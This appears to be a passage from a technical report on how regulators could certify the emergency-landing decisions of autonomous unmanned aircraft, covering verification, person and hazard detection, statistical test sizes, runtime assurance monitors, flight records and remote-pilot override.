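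The model was small, with a single flight plan of fixed length, and the only uncertainty was how many time steps the aircraft took to reach each waypoint and to land. Even so, Spin could prove that the aircraft reached the last two waypoints in the right order but could not finish checking the same property for all the waypoints, even with much more memory. Humphrey and Muñoz also wrote their model by hand from C++ and Python code, so a copying mistake could hide a fault or create one, a weakness that VEC123 did not have.

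### From the simulator to outdoor flights

Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, went further by repeating simulated failures with a real aircraft. They studied Drone Response, a system for search-and-rescue drones that their group had developed over eight years. They tested it with 11,160 simulated flights rather than model checking, which they consider impractical for a complete system of this kind. In each flight, a command arrived at an awkward moment or something else went wrong, such as interference with the satellite signal. The flights took 248 hours of computing.

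The failures fell into 11 types. Three were mistakes in the criteria for passing a test, and eight were real faults. Over 18 months, the developers had found only one of the eight, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. In one fault, the drone ignored a command to land while it was hovering. In another, it ignored an operator who tried to take control early in the take-off. Attempts to take control failed every time in the first second, in 65 per cent of runs between one and five seconds, and never after that.

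Faults like these matter for the 2013 rule because they occur after the decision. A decision program could be proved to choose the right field, and the aircraft might still not land there. The VEC123 proofs rule this out by assuming that flight control carries out the Executive's commands.

The researchers then tested six of the faults outdoors with a six-rotor drone, using the same version of the autopilot software as in simulation and changing only the flight coordinates. They did not fly the remaining two real faults because one depended on satellite interference that they couldn't easily reproduce outdoors, and the other could have led to a crash. Flight tests therefore can't check a simulator evenly, since engineers are less willing to fly the more dangerous cases.

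NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with a formally verified program on board that warns of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite signal. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), the engineers justified flying it with a proof that the generated code was correct, and with tests and measurements showing that it would not crash or use too much time or memory. A proof that a program makes the right choice would need similar tests and measurements to support it, because the program could still make that choice too late.

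### What a regulator should ask for

A regulator should first ask the applicant to compare its environment model with the simulator, and the simulator with real flights, using encounters that nobody used to adjust either one. The applicant should report the direction of each difference and subtract any unsafe difference from the safety margin. If the model overstates the separation between aircraft by 109 feet, for example, the separation in the model would have to be at least 609 feet to support a claim of 500 feet.

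The applicant should also list the assumptions behind each property. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018) that a verification result holds only if the real environment matches the model. For the collision property, VEC123's researchers assumed that the sensor would detect every intruder, that the planner would find a route around it and that flight control would follow the route. Each assumption needs its own evidence. Balachandran and Munoz argue that once engineers have verified the algorithms, they can focus testing on whether such assumptions are realistic. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) proposes testing at the edges of the assumptions. For the 500-foot test, that would mean simulating encounters with a sensor range of 16,700 feet and slightly less,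 since the proof does not cover shorter ranges.

To judge coverage, a regulator needs to know what the environment model varied, what it kept fixed and which parts of the decision program the search never reached. It should ask for the same information about the simulated flights. A list of their fuel loads would have shown that VEC123 never ran short of fuel.

The applicant should report how long each check took, whether it finished and how the time grew as engineers added detail to the model. Webster and colleagues found that Spin needed only milliseconds to check a simple program against a Rule of the Air, whereas the agent programs took minutes or hours. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes Agent Java PathFinder, the checker used for VEC123, as particularly slow. If all 23 properties took as long as the fuel check, checking them one after another would take almost two days. That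 is manageable, but an applicant whose checks take weeks will be tempted to skip them after a small software change or to leave something out of the model. The regulator should know about anything left out, and a search that ran out of time or memory should not count as a proof.

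## Showing that no safer option existed

When an aircraft lands somewhere dangerous, the applicant has to show that the aircraft had nowhere safer to go, and a proof about the decision program can't show that.

Suppose an aircraft landed on an empty road when a flat, deserted field lay four miles away behind a ridge. Its software might have mistaken the field for a pond. Its planner might have run out of time before searching behind the ridge, or found the field but wrongly predicted that people would be there. Or the aircraft might have taken off with too little fuel to reach the field. Showing that it had no alternative therefore means supporting four claims, which need different evidence.

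| Claim | How the aircraft loses the field if the claim is false | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors reported the scene correctly | The software mistakes grass for water | Detection tests in new places, and evidence about the training data |
| The planner found the safe options there were | The search stops short of the ridge | Comparison with pilots and with a slow, exhaustive search |
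| The predicted harms were right | The planner expects people who never come | Comparison of predictions with what happened |
| Earlier choices had not removed the safe options | The aircraft left with too little fuel | Checks on fuel and route throughout the flight |

If the regulator takes the rule to mean that no safer option actually existed, a single false claim that none existed violates it. If the regulator instead holds the aircraft to the standard of a competent pilot, the aircraft may make the mistakes such a pilot would make, but the applicant still has to measure how often it does.

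### Detecting people and hazards

Much of the best evidence about detecting people from the air comes from search-and-rescue drones. It applies to landing because, from above, a missing hiker looks much like someone lying in a landing field. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, trained a small standard detector on thermal images and tested it on recordings not used in training. It found 54.5 per cent of the people, with about one false alarm every seven images.

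They then filmed a trail in colour with a drone, and counted a person as found if the person's location was among the 16 that the detector ranked most likely. From 117 metres, the detector's best set-up found someone walking in red on bright gravel in 92 per cent of samples. When a person in earth-coloured clothes kept still, no set-up found them in more than 7.5 per cent of samples at any height from 60 metres up. A bright vest raised the best figures to 95 per cent at 60 metres and 100 per cent at 90. The samples were small and came from one site, and the person's pose and cover changed along with the height, so the test can't show which factor mattered most. But an aircraft looking for an empty field has to detect anyone asleep in it, including people who aren't wearing bright clothes.

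Detectors find people more reliably when the aircraft flies lower, but by then it may be too late to go elsewhere. Sarmah (2026), in *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning*, reports a detector that found 41 per cent of its targets in a standard set of drone images, but nearly all of its targets in test flights at 16 to 25 metres. A multi-rotor drone with some battery left can climb away from a field at 20 metres, but a fixed-wing aircraft with a dead engine can't. The relevant error rate is therefore the one at the height where the aircraft can still choose another option.

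A manufacturer could make a poor landing-site detector look excellent by quoting only its *precision*, the share of its alarms that are correct, and omitting its *recall*, the share of real hazards that it finds. In *See&Say* (2026), which concerns delivery drones, three systems built on object detectors had precision between 96 and almost 100 per cent but marked only about 8 per cent of the unsafe area as unsafe. The best method in the study combined depth estimates with a model that interprets images and text, and it found about 87 per cent of the unsafe area. It also marked about 11 per cent of the safe area as unsafe, which removes landing options for an aircraft in trouble.

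*Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection* (2026) reports a system trained on artificial images that, in real suburban video, aimed for open grassy medians in 94 per cent of frames. This result is encouraging for training on simulated scenes, but a median usually lies between lanes of traffic, so an aircraft that drifted a few metres in the wind could still end up on the road.

### Learning assurance

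Engineers can trace each requirement for ordinary flight software to the code that implements it. They can't do this for a trained network, because none of its code defines what a person looks like. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence about the data and the training. Its guidance on machine learning is meant to establish, among other things, that the data are correct, complete and representative, that the network has learned enough from them without fitting them too closely, and that it has no unintended behaviour. A research project for EASA describes a W-shaped process in which engineers independently check the data and the trained model, and also test the finished system. EASA (2026) has since proposed guidance for more advanced automation, including operations with no human user present.

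For a landing-site detector, the applicant would first list the conditions in which it must work, such as height, season, light, camera and kind of ground, and then count the training images for each combination. If the data contained thousands of people walking in summer but only a dozen lying still in brown coats, the applicant would see the gap before running any test. Images from the wrong viewpoint don't fill such gaps. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), two leading detectors designed for ground-level photographs performed 30 and 50 per cent worse on aerial images.

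The applicant also has to show that the detector works on scenes that were not in its training data. Test results may not show this if the test images resemble or duplicate training images. Venkat and Anjali found that in one public dataset, images from every block of recordings appeared in both the training set and the test set. When they kept whole blocks out of training, the recall of a detector they had designed fell from 32.7 to 12.3 per cent. In their copy of another dataset, 66 of the 103 test images were exact duplicates of training images. They also describe a detector that had 84 per cent recall on that second dataset but, on 18,759 frames from a real search, produced no useful lead and missed members of the search team.

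A detector can also raise more false alarms in a new place. Venkat and Anjali set their detectors' threshold for reporting a person to allow a fixed number of false alarms at one location. At new locations, the standard detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times that number. The extra false alarms are a nuisance for a search team, but an aircraft that mistakes a bush for a person can rule out the only safe field.

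Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021), in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, proposed three levels of evidence for systems that choose emergency landing sites. At the lowest level, the applicant merely declares that the system works. The middle level requires tests on public datasets and on video from the area where the aircraft will fly, which a small drone with the same camera could collect beforehand. At the highest level, an independent party validates the claim and the tests cover a wide range of light and weather. This range matters because their own network did reasonably well on a picture from its usual dataset but clearly failed on one taken at sunset. A regulator should accept nothing below the middle level for this claim, and should treat results on public datasets with suspicion until the applicant explains how it separated the test images from the training images.

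### Finding the safe sites in time

A planner can miss or reject a suitable field even with perfect sensors. In *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models that judged possible landing sites from aerial and satellite images. In Potsdam, 96.7 per cent of the sites approved by the most cautious model were suitable, but it approved only 50.9 per cent of all suitable sites. The model with the best overall balance scored 83.0 and 77.2 per cent on the same two measures.

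Both kinds of mistake matter under the 2013 rule, because approving a bad site or rejecting the only good one can put the aircraft among people. The recall figures also overstate performance, because the researchers measured recall only on sites that a separate program had proposed. A suitable field that the program never proposed doesn't count as a miss.

An aircraft needs only one safe site. If a planner has a 49 per cent chance of missing each safe site, independently of the others, it will miss all of them 12 per cent of the time when there are three and 3 per cent when there are five. In practice the misses won't be independent, since low sun or an unfamiliar crop can make the planner miss every field in a valley at once. The applicant should therefore report how often the planner found no safe site although at least one existed, with separate figures for emergencies with only one or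 two safe sites.

Time limits can determine whether an aircraft finds a safer option. Guerin and colleagues needed less than 5 seconds to double-check part of an image for roads, but more than a minute for the whole image. They therefore have one program propose a site and another check only that part of the image. If the check fails, the aircraft tries another site only if it can do so safely, and otherwise ends the flight under a parachute. An aircraft 120 metres up and sinking at 5 metres per second has 24 seconds, enough for perhaps three or four attempts. *See&Say* is slower still and suggests running its method about every 15 seconds. A sensible planner would update a list of landing sites throughout the flight, so that it already has candidates when the alert comes. The applicant should run the tests on the aircraft's own computer with the real deadline, because both the 5-second figure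 and most published timings come from much more powerful machines.

An exhaustive computer search, run on the ground after the emergency, can show whether the planner missed a safer option. A circle with a radius of four miles contains about 1.3 million squares measuring 10 metres on each side. A program that spent a tenth of a second on each square, checking its slope, surface and obstacles and whether the aircraft could reach it, would take about 36 hours. That is too slow to use in flight but feasible for a few hundred recorded emergencies. The maps used in the search may be out of date, so people should visit a sample of the fields.

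Qualified pilots can provide a second list if they work from the same camera images under the same time limit. They might notice that a field is a school playground, which a search for flat ground could easily miss. The search might also find a clearing that no pilot spotted. Assessors have good reason to look more closely where the two lists disagree.

### Breaking down a pilot's judgement

Costello and Xu (2021), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, started from how pilots choose a landing site. Their example was landing the H-60, a large military helicopter, on unprepared ground. They interviewed senior US naval officers who qualify helicopter commanders, and followed several junior pilots through the qualification. Navy pilots learn a checklist called SWEEP, for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. Costello and Xu turned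 it into eight pass-or-fail assessments of a site.

| Assessment | Limit for the H-60 |
|---|---|
| Size | A clear circle 75 feet across |
| Slope | At most 5 degrees front to back and 2 degrees side to side |
| Obstructions | None in the circle that would hinder a safe landing |
| Wind | A headwind of 2 to 20 knots and a crosswind below 5 knots |
| Power | A 10 per cent margin throughout the approach |
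| Elevation | Below 3,000 feet |
| Way in | A valid route to a hover above the site |
| Way out | A valid escape route back to the starting point |

The aircraft may land only if all eight yes-or-no results are "yes", which is one of 256 possible combinations. It keeps checking until touchdown and leaves by the escape route if anything changes. Costello and Xu wrote the requirements in a theorem prover and tried them on 11 hypothetical sites. The model accepted the one site that met every condition and rejected the other ten, each of which failed a single condition. Four naval commanders with authority to qualify pilots agreed that the assessments would be sufficient if the assumptions behind them were valid.

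This is a good way to make judgement open to inspection. Certifying officials don't need to predict which spot the helicopter will choose, because they know the limits it will stay within. But much of the judgement now lies in the method's assumptions. It assumes that the sensors are adequate and that the software can tell a tumbleweed, which the rotors will blow away, from a bush that could tip the helicopter over. Costello and Xu also say that their model doesn't formally verify the software.

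The numerical limits also need testing. Costello and Xu describe an empty football field at sea level in calm wind as an easy case that would pass, but it would fail the limits in their list because calm wind doesn't provide a headwind of 2 knots. Presumably they didn't mean to require one, but a program that followed the list literally would reject the field. Under the 2013 rule, limits that are too strict can create the emergency that excuses a dangerous landing, even though they look cautious.

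The assessments also don't measure how thoroughly the helicopter looks for sites, and they provide no way to choose when every site fails. In that case, the helicopter goes home before its fuel gets too low. An aircraft that cannot get home still needs the ranking of harms to choose a site.

### Predicting the harm

The planner also has to predict what a site will be like when the aircraft arrives. Hua and colleagues give the example of a school playground, which is as flat at ten on a weekday morning as at midnight, but suitable only at midnight. They showed an AI model 200 sets of four sites. It correctly classed the best site as suitable and the worst as unsuitable in 68 per cent of the sets from Potsdam and 67 per cent of those from Nanjing. Without map data about what was nearby, those figures fell to 40 and 44 per cent. Most of the outright errors involved details of timing or context,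 such as a note that a square was empty at 5 a.m. The researchers report that leaving out 80 difficult cases lowers the error rate to 5 per cent, but a regulator should include those cases because emergencies are often difficult.

Researchers disagree even about whether a road can be a safe place to land. Guerin and colleagues rate an accident with ground vehicles as the worst possible outcome, because it can kill several people, and their software avoids all roads. de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments*, treat a road with no traffic as a valid landing site. Their system might well choose the empty road in the low-fuel landing, which Guerin's would reject.

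The second system does store past risk. It records the highest risk seen at each spot, so a road stays marked as risky after a car has driven off. This is a simple, cautious way to predict that another car may come. But someone who walks across a field also leaves a trail of ground marked as risky, which could rule out the last good site.

If the planner supplies probabilities, the applicant can check them against what happens. Suppose the planner gives each of 2,000 sites a 1 in 100 chance of having someone on it at the moment of landing. About 20 sites should have people on them. If 60 do, the planner understates the risk by a factor of three, and a limit of 1 in 100 actually allows 3 in 100. The applicant can do these checks on ordinary flights, without any emergencies. The planner can make predictions about the fields it passes, and a camera on the ground can record who was there.

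### How many emergencies are enough

An applicant would like to say that its aircraft never misses a safe site when there is one. Tests can only put an upper limit on how often it does. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p ≈ 3/n

so after n trials without a failure, the applicant can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

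De la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues ran 100 simulated landings in each of four busy city scenes. The system avoided high-risk objects in 93, 100, 96 and 90 per cent of them, compared with 45 to 66 per cent for landing at random. Even in the scene with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent. To support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an applicant would need about 3,000 emergencies without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. After fixing the fault, the applicant can't rerun the same emergencies and count them again.

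Real emergencies are too rare for this. The following invented figures give an idea of the scale:

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Emergency landings | 1 per 10,000 flight hours |
| Planner misses every safe site although one exists | 1 in 50 emergencies |
| People are at the site it chooses instead | 1 in 20 of those |

Multiplying the three gives one landing among people despite an available safe site per 10 million flight hours. A fleet that flew 100,000 hours a year would have one such landing per century. The fleet would take 300 years to have 3,000 emergencies, so most of the trials have to be simulated.

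Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one applies to the cases left by the one before. Suppose half the emergencies happen over towns, and all the misses and all the people are there. The planner then misses every safe site in 1 in 25 emergencies over towns, and people are at the alternative site in 1 in 10. The averages are still 1 in 50 and 1 in 20, but the rate of landings among people is twice what multiplying those averages gives.

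A regulator should not look only at the rate at which an aircraft lands among people. An aircraft that had an emergency only once in 500,000 hours, but missed the safe site every time, would also land among people once per 10 million hours, even though it never followed the rule. The regulator therefore needs one limit on harm per flight hour and another on how often the aircraft misses a safe site in an emergency.

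### What makes simulated trials count

De la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues note that safety rules often restrict tests over populated areas, and that purely virtual simulators may not reproduce the look and lighting of real streets. They therefore used *ViVa-SAFELAND* (2025), a tool that moves a simulated aircraft through real aerial video, which allows tests with footage of real crowds at no risk to anyone. But the people in the video can't react to the aircraft, and the aircraft can't fly beyond what the camera filmed, so the tool is better for testing the final descent than the search for a distant field.

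The trials also have to be independent. The 100 landings in each scene started from random positions, but they shared the same street, light and pedestrians. The 3 per cent limit therefore applies only to that scene. As evidence about cities in general, four scenes are closer to four trials than to 400. An applicant should draw its emergencies at random from the routes, hours, seasons and failures its fleet will meet, preferably with the regulator making the draw. It should also freeze the software and set the pass mark before testing, as Venkat and Anjali did for their main tests.

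Something independent of the system under test must judge whether it succeeded. In the city trials, the program that judged each landing used the same image-recognition network as the aircraft, so both could overlook the same person. The researchers checked for this by labelling one video by hand, and the success rate was 98 per cent by either method. The results also depend on the definition of success, which was that nothing high-risk lay within half a metre of the landing. In the scene with 90 per cent success, the aircraft landed within a metre of something high-risk in 20 per cent of trials. A regulator that required a 2-metre margin would have passed far fewer landings.

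Finally, 3,000 trials without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate only in the simulator. If everyone in the simulator wears bright clothes, the real rate could be much higher. The applicant can look for such differences by flying real approaches to closed fields, with dummies in various clothes and positions, and repeating them in simulation.

### Emergencies of the aircraft's own making

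An aircraft can choose the least dangerous option at every moment and still cause its own emergency. The drone that Guerin and colleagues studied hovers when it temporarily loses an outside service, returns to base if it loses communications for good, looks for a landing site if it can no longer navigate, and opens a parachute as a last resort. Hovering is reasonable, but it drains the battery, and after a few minutes the drone may no longer be able to reach a park where it could have landed. The regulator therefore has to decide how far back to look when judging whether the drone had a safer option.

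Looking back only as far as the alert keeps the question manageable. The applicant can list the options at that moment and check the choice, and investigators can reconstruct it from the flight's records. Other rules already cover fuel planning. But an aircraft could fly past three airfields with its fuel running down, receive the alert when only dangerous sites remained, and still pass the test. A manufacturer could also improve its results by delaying the alert.

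Looking further back makes sense because the choices that would have made a difference usually come early. A small detour for fuel an hour earlier does more for safety than the best choice between landing on a road and landing in a field of power lines. But if the assessment goes as far back as the decision to take off, every dangerous landing would break the rule, because staying on the ground was always an option and nearly always the safest one. Hindsight also makes early choices look worse than they were, for instance when the wind changed in a way that nobody had forecast. And the aircraft didn't make all of those choices. If the operator loaded too little fuel, the operator should be held responsible.

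It would be better to require the aircraft to look ahead:

□(airborne → B safeSiteInReach)

At every moment in the air, the program must believe that it can reach at least one safe landing site with some fuel to spare. Costello and Xu's procedure includes a version of this requirement. Before each attempt to find a site, the helicopter checks that it has enough fuel to return to a safe landing field, and goes home if it doesn't. It must also have an escape route before it begins an approach. Under such a requirement, an aircraft commits a violation by flying past the last airfield, whether or not an emergency follows.

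It also gives investigators a natural limit on how far back to look. They can go back to the last moment when a safe site was in reach and ask why the aircraft flew on. The aircraft is at fault if it simply continued along its route, but not if an engine failed without warning.

The requirement would rule out some useful flights, because a delivery route across a dense city may have stretches with no safe landing site within reach. The regulator could allow gaps of, say, two minutes, and count the chance of an emergency during them towards the limit on harm per flight hour. The sites on the aircraft's list would need the same evidence as any others, because a field listed as safe could turn out to be a pond.

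## Limits and records during flight

An aircraft that must always have a safe landing site within reach needs an onboard system to check this throughout the flight and act before the last site is out of reach. The usual method is *runtime assurance*. A runtime monitor, simple enough to verify thoroughly, compares the aircraft's state with a limit. If the aircraft is about to cross the limit, a switch takes control from the complex program flying the aircraft and starts a simple fallback manoeuvre.

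*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the arrangement as a filter that lets the complex program's commands through unless they would be unsafe. Because the filter doesn't depend on how that program works, it can guard one that nobody knows how to verify, such as a learned planner. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues advise against using a filter where engineers can verify the program exhaustively, since it adds cost and more parts that can fail. Engineers can probably do that for a small decision program that follows a ranking, so the filter is more useful for the planner and the flight path.

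The main aviation standard is ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. Its architecture has an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more fallbacks, called recovery functions. All these parts must meet the level of assurance that the complex program would otherwise have needed, so the same burden of proof falls on simpler software. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of whom helped to write the 2021 edition, explain the reasoning behind it in *ASTM F3269*.

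The applicant must also show that, in every condition in which the complex program will operate, a monitor would detect misbehaviour and a fallback would keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the applicant must develop it or rule out flying in that condition. This requirement is hard to meet for emergencies, because an aircraft with a failed engine over a city may have no safe fallback.

### Turning back at a boundary

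Suppose an unmanned aircraft may not cross the edge of a town. The monitor has to act while the fallback can still prevent the crossing. Checking only that the aircraft is on the right side of the line is not enough, because an aircraft 50 metres away and flying straight at the line may be unable to turn in time.

Let the fallback be a level turn at a fixed bank angle φ. At speed v, the radius of the turn is v²/(g tan φ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary gets closer by one radius before it is flying parallel to it. Allowing a time τ to detect the problem and roll into the turn, and a distance e for errors in position, the monitor must switch at a distance of at least

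d = vτ + v²/(g tan φ) + e

In an invented example, the aircraft flies at 30 metres per second, banks at 30 degrees, needs 2 seconds to react and can measure its position to within 10 metres. The distance is 229 metres, made up of 60 for the reaction time, 159 for the turn radius and 10 for the position error. At twice the speed it is 766 metres, because the turn radius grows with the square of the speed.

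The monitor has to switch earlier when the wind blows towards the town. In a wind of 10 metres per second, the aircraft covers 80 metres while reacting and another 251 before it stops getting closer, so the monitor has to switch at 341 metres. If the monitor used the calm-weather figure, the aircraft would cross the line by about 100 metres.

The aircraft also needs somewhere to go after the turn. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling as a fallback for fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop in the air. But in the same wind, an aircraft circling at a constant bank drifts about 333 metres towards the town on every lap. The fallback must therefore correct for wind or fly away from the boundary.

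In Hobbs and colleagues' version of the problem, the fallback always turns the same way. An aircraft flying along the boundary therefore needs no room if that turn leads away from the town, but two turning radii if it leads towards it. Allowing turns in both directions would let the aircraft fly closer to the boundary without an intervention, but engineers would have to verify both manoeuvres and the choice between them.

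### When the fallback is dangerous too

Many fallbacks, unlike a turn in empty air, can cause harm. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center study of low-altitude cargo delivery in which the monitor ends the flight if the aircraft breaches its permitted area, to keep it away from populated places. Bringing the aircraft down is sensible over empty land, but under the 2013 rule it is a dangerous option if there may be walkers below. A monitor that does so automatically does not check whether the aircraft could turn back instead.

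A monitor that triggers an immediate landing whenever fuel is low has the same weakness, and could land the aircraft in the field that has people in it. The applicant has to show either that the fallback is harmless wherever the monitor can trigger it, or that the monitor compares several fallbacks using the order of harms.

Several monitors can also command incompatible manoeuvres. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, designers must provide clear priority logic so that the switch receives a single instruction, but the standard does not prescribe that logic. The researchers recommend further study of how to settle such conflicts.

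NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center built priorities into its Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). In slides titled *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog show separate monitors for the ground, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and forced landings. Each monitor can request a manoeuvre and attach a consequence to it, and the Moral Compass component selects the request with the highest consequence. Its rules cover when safety comes before the mission and when human life comes before the aircraft. Hook and Skoog say that ASTM set up its working group to capture this design.

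Ranking warnings in this way can miss a better option. Suppose the ground monitor signals a left turn to avoid a hill, while the boundary monitor signals a right turn to avoid a town. If protecting people ranks above protecting the aircraft, the aircraft turns right and may hit the hill. That is the correct choice between those two turns, but climbing straight ahead might have cleared both the hill and the town. An applicant should therefore label every available fallback with all the harms it risks and rank the fallbacks instead of the warnings.

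The evidence for EVAA is mixed. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* reports that EVAA could resolve priority conflicts between hazards, but the team had switched from flight tests to simulators because of the Covid-19 lockdown. A later campaign put EVAA and its ground-collision module on a light aircraft with a commercially available autopilot. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. The aircraft avoided terrain in re-creations of real accidents, but the flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. Because the flights tested ground avoidance, they provide little evidence about conflicts between monitors.

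### The ranked requirements of the F-16 system

The module was developed from the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter, whose development is unusually well documented. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery manoeuvre over a digital map of the terrain. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5g, then returns control once the aircraft is clear.

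Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* reports more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in flight during 22 years of development on a research F-16. In later tests, crews simulated every run before flying it. They began with at least four seconds in which a recovery would still work and reduced this margin in steps to 1.5 seconds. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved by the system in service, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020.

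Its designers ranked three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. This order makes sense because the system takes control of an aircraft that is usually in no danger. In Skoog's slides, doing no harm means manoeuvring only with reasonable certainty that this won't make matters worse. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) notes that published designs have mostly concentrated on avoiding nuisance, so doing no harm has had less attention.

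The second requirement kept pilots from turning the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough to get it turned off. In a 1995 study to find an acceptable moment to intervene, pilots flew towards the ground and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an intervention would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when recovery was possible.

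Needless interventions are a problem even without a pilot on board, because they can ruin a good choice. The F-16 system must not activate during landings. An unmanned aircraft gliding onto an empty road needs the same exemption, or the monitor could pull it up and leave it too slow to reach the road. But a program that wrongly signaled a landing would disable the monitor, so the landing signal needs as much assurance as the monitor.

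LeClair and colleagues turned the ranking into proposed numbers for light civil aircraft, in research that the FAA sponsored but has not adopted as policy. The system could fail to clear terrain at a rate of up to 1 in 1,000 flight hours. The limit for false activations that create a risk of collision is stricter, at 1 in 10,000 hours near airports and 1 in 100,000 en route. They judge the overall benefit by a risk ratio:

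risk ratio = collisions with the system / collisions without it

Suppose a fleet would have 100 collisions without the system and 17 with it: 10 that the system was not designed to prevent, 5 that it tries but fails to prevent, and 2 that it causes. The ratio of 0.17 is excellent, but an applicant should separately report the 2 collisions that the system causes. Under the 2013 rule, these are the most serious, because the aircraft could safely have carried on and took a dangerous option instead.

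By the 3/n rule, supporting a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, nearly 5,000 times the test campaign's total. LeClair and colleagues consider it necessary to run large numbers of randomised simulations.

### What the aircraft must record

The F-16 system must record data about each automatic recovery. An investigator judging whether a dangerous choice was forced also needs to know what the alternatives were. The table uses invented details for the low-fuel landing.

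| Record | Example | What it lets an investigator check |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, with the sensor data behind them | Fuel for six minutes; camera images | Whether the fuel reading was current and the images support the beliefs |
| Options offered, sites rejected and area searched | Road, power lines, field with people; nothing searched behind the ridge | Whether the planner rejected the safe field or never looked there |
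| Harms predicted for each option | 1 in 200 chance of a car on the road | Whether the prediction was reasonable |
| Option taken, and who or what selected it | Road, selected by the decision program | Whether the program, a monitor or the remote pilot was in control |
| Time available | 90 seconds before the last site was out of reach | Whether a longer search was possible |

The record should also identify the software version and the order of harms in force. It should give times where possible, since they matter more than distances. Skoog makes this point about recoveries from a dive, where a time already takes account of speed, angle and what the aircraft can do. Likewise, it is more useful to know how long the aircraft had left to turn towards a field than to know that the field was four miles away.

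The aircraft has to save these items directly from the program's memory when it makes the choice. An explanation written afterwards cannot replace them. A crash may destroy the memory, so the aircraft should also transmit a short version while it still has a link.

An investigator can first give the recorded beliefs and options to a copy of the same software. If the copy chooses differently, either the record is incomplete or the aircraft was not running the program that engineers verified. If the copy makes the same choice and that choice follows the ranking, the investigator can next examine the planner and sensors by comparing the labels with the images and the images with the ground, and then running the exhaustive search for safer sites described earlier.

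The operator should keep the records of uneventful flights too, because they show how often the planner overlooks fields when nothing depends on it.

### Suspension and re-approval

A regulator could require operators, as a condition of approval, to submit records beyond those the law already requires. These would cover every dangerous choice and every monitor activation, even when nobody was hurt. The response to each event should depend on its cause.

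A single replay showing that the program took an option when it had a better one justifies suspending the approval, because the applicant had proved that this could not happen and every aircraft in the fleet runs the same program. Missing a safe landing site is different, because the regulator accepted that the planner would sometimes do so. Suppose the approved rate was 1 miss in 50 emergencies and the fleet misses a safe site in 3 of its first 20. At the approved rate, the chance of three or more misses is about 0.7 per cent, which is strong evidence that the true rate is higher. The regulator could then restrict the fleet to routes with plenty of landing sites while engineers find out why.

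Monitor activations can give warning of a problem before any aircraft crosses a limit. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how long the fallback is in control. If that time doubles after a software update, something has probably gone wrong with the complex program.

ASTM says the 2021 edition of F3269 allows upgrades to the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the approval. This is reasonable for the limits that a monitor enforces, since the monitor works the same way whatever program it guards. But it is not enough for the 2013 rule, because an updated planner might stop recognising small fields and send more aircraft onto roads without ever triggering a monitor. How much evidence the applicant must renew therefore depends on what changed.

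| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| Planner or detector | Detection and search tests, accuracy of predicted harms |
| Order of harms | Agreed scenarios, proof that the program follows the new order |
| Decision program | Proof, comparison with simulated flight |
| Monitor or fallback | Verification of the monitor, coverage, rate of false activations |
| Aircraft's speed, weight or turning ability | Switching distances, reachable landing sites, flight tests |

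Every change also calls for a test of the whole system, as the ICAROUS repair did. Engineers can run the new decision program on thousands of choices from the fleet's records and explain each one that comes out differently. They can also run a new planner on recorded images, but those images show only what the old planner pointed the camera at, so the new planner needs fresh tests too.

### The remote pilot's override

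F3269 allows a person to serve as the fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a learned autopilot with an automatic fallback and a pilot who can take over if the automatic fallback also fails. An applicant certifying an unmanned aircraft may likewise want to count on its remote pilot to catch a bad choice.

That argument works when the emergency develops slowly. With 20 minutes of fuel left, a remote pilot can study a map, telephone someone near the field and reject the aircraft's choice. The record of an override is also evidence of what a qualified pilot preferred to the program's choice in a real emergency, although assessors still have to check who was right. If the pilot didn't intervene, that may not show agreement, because the pilot may have been looking at another screen.

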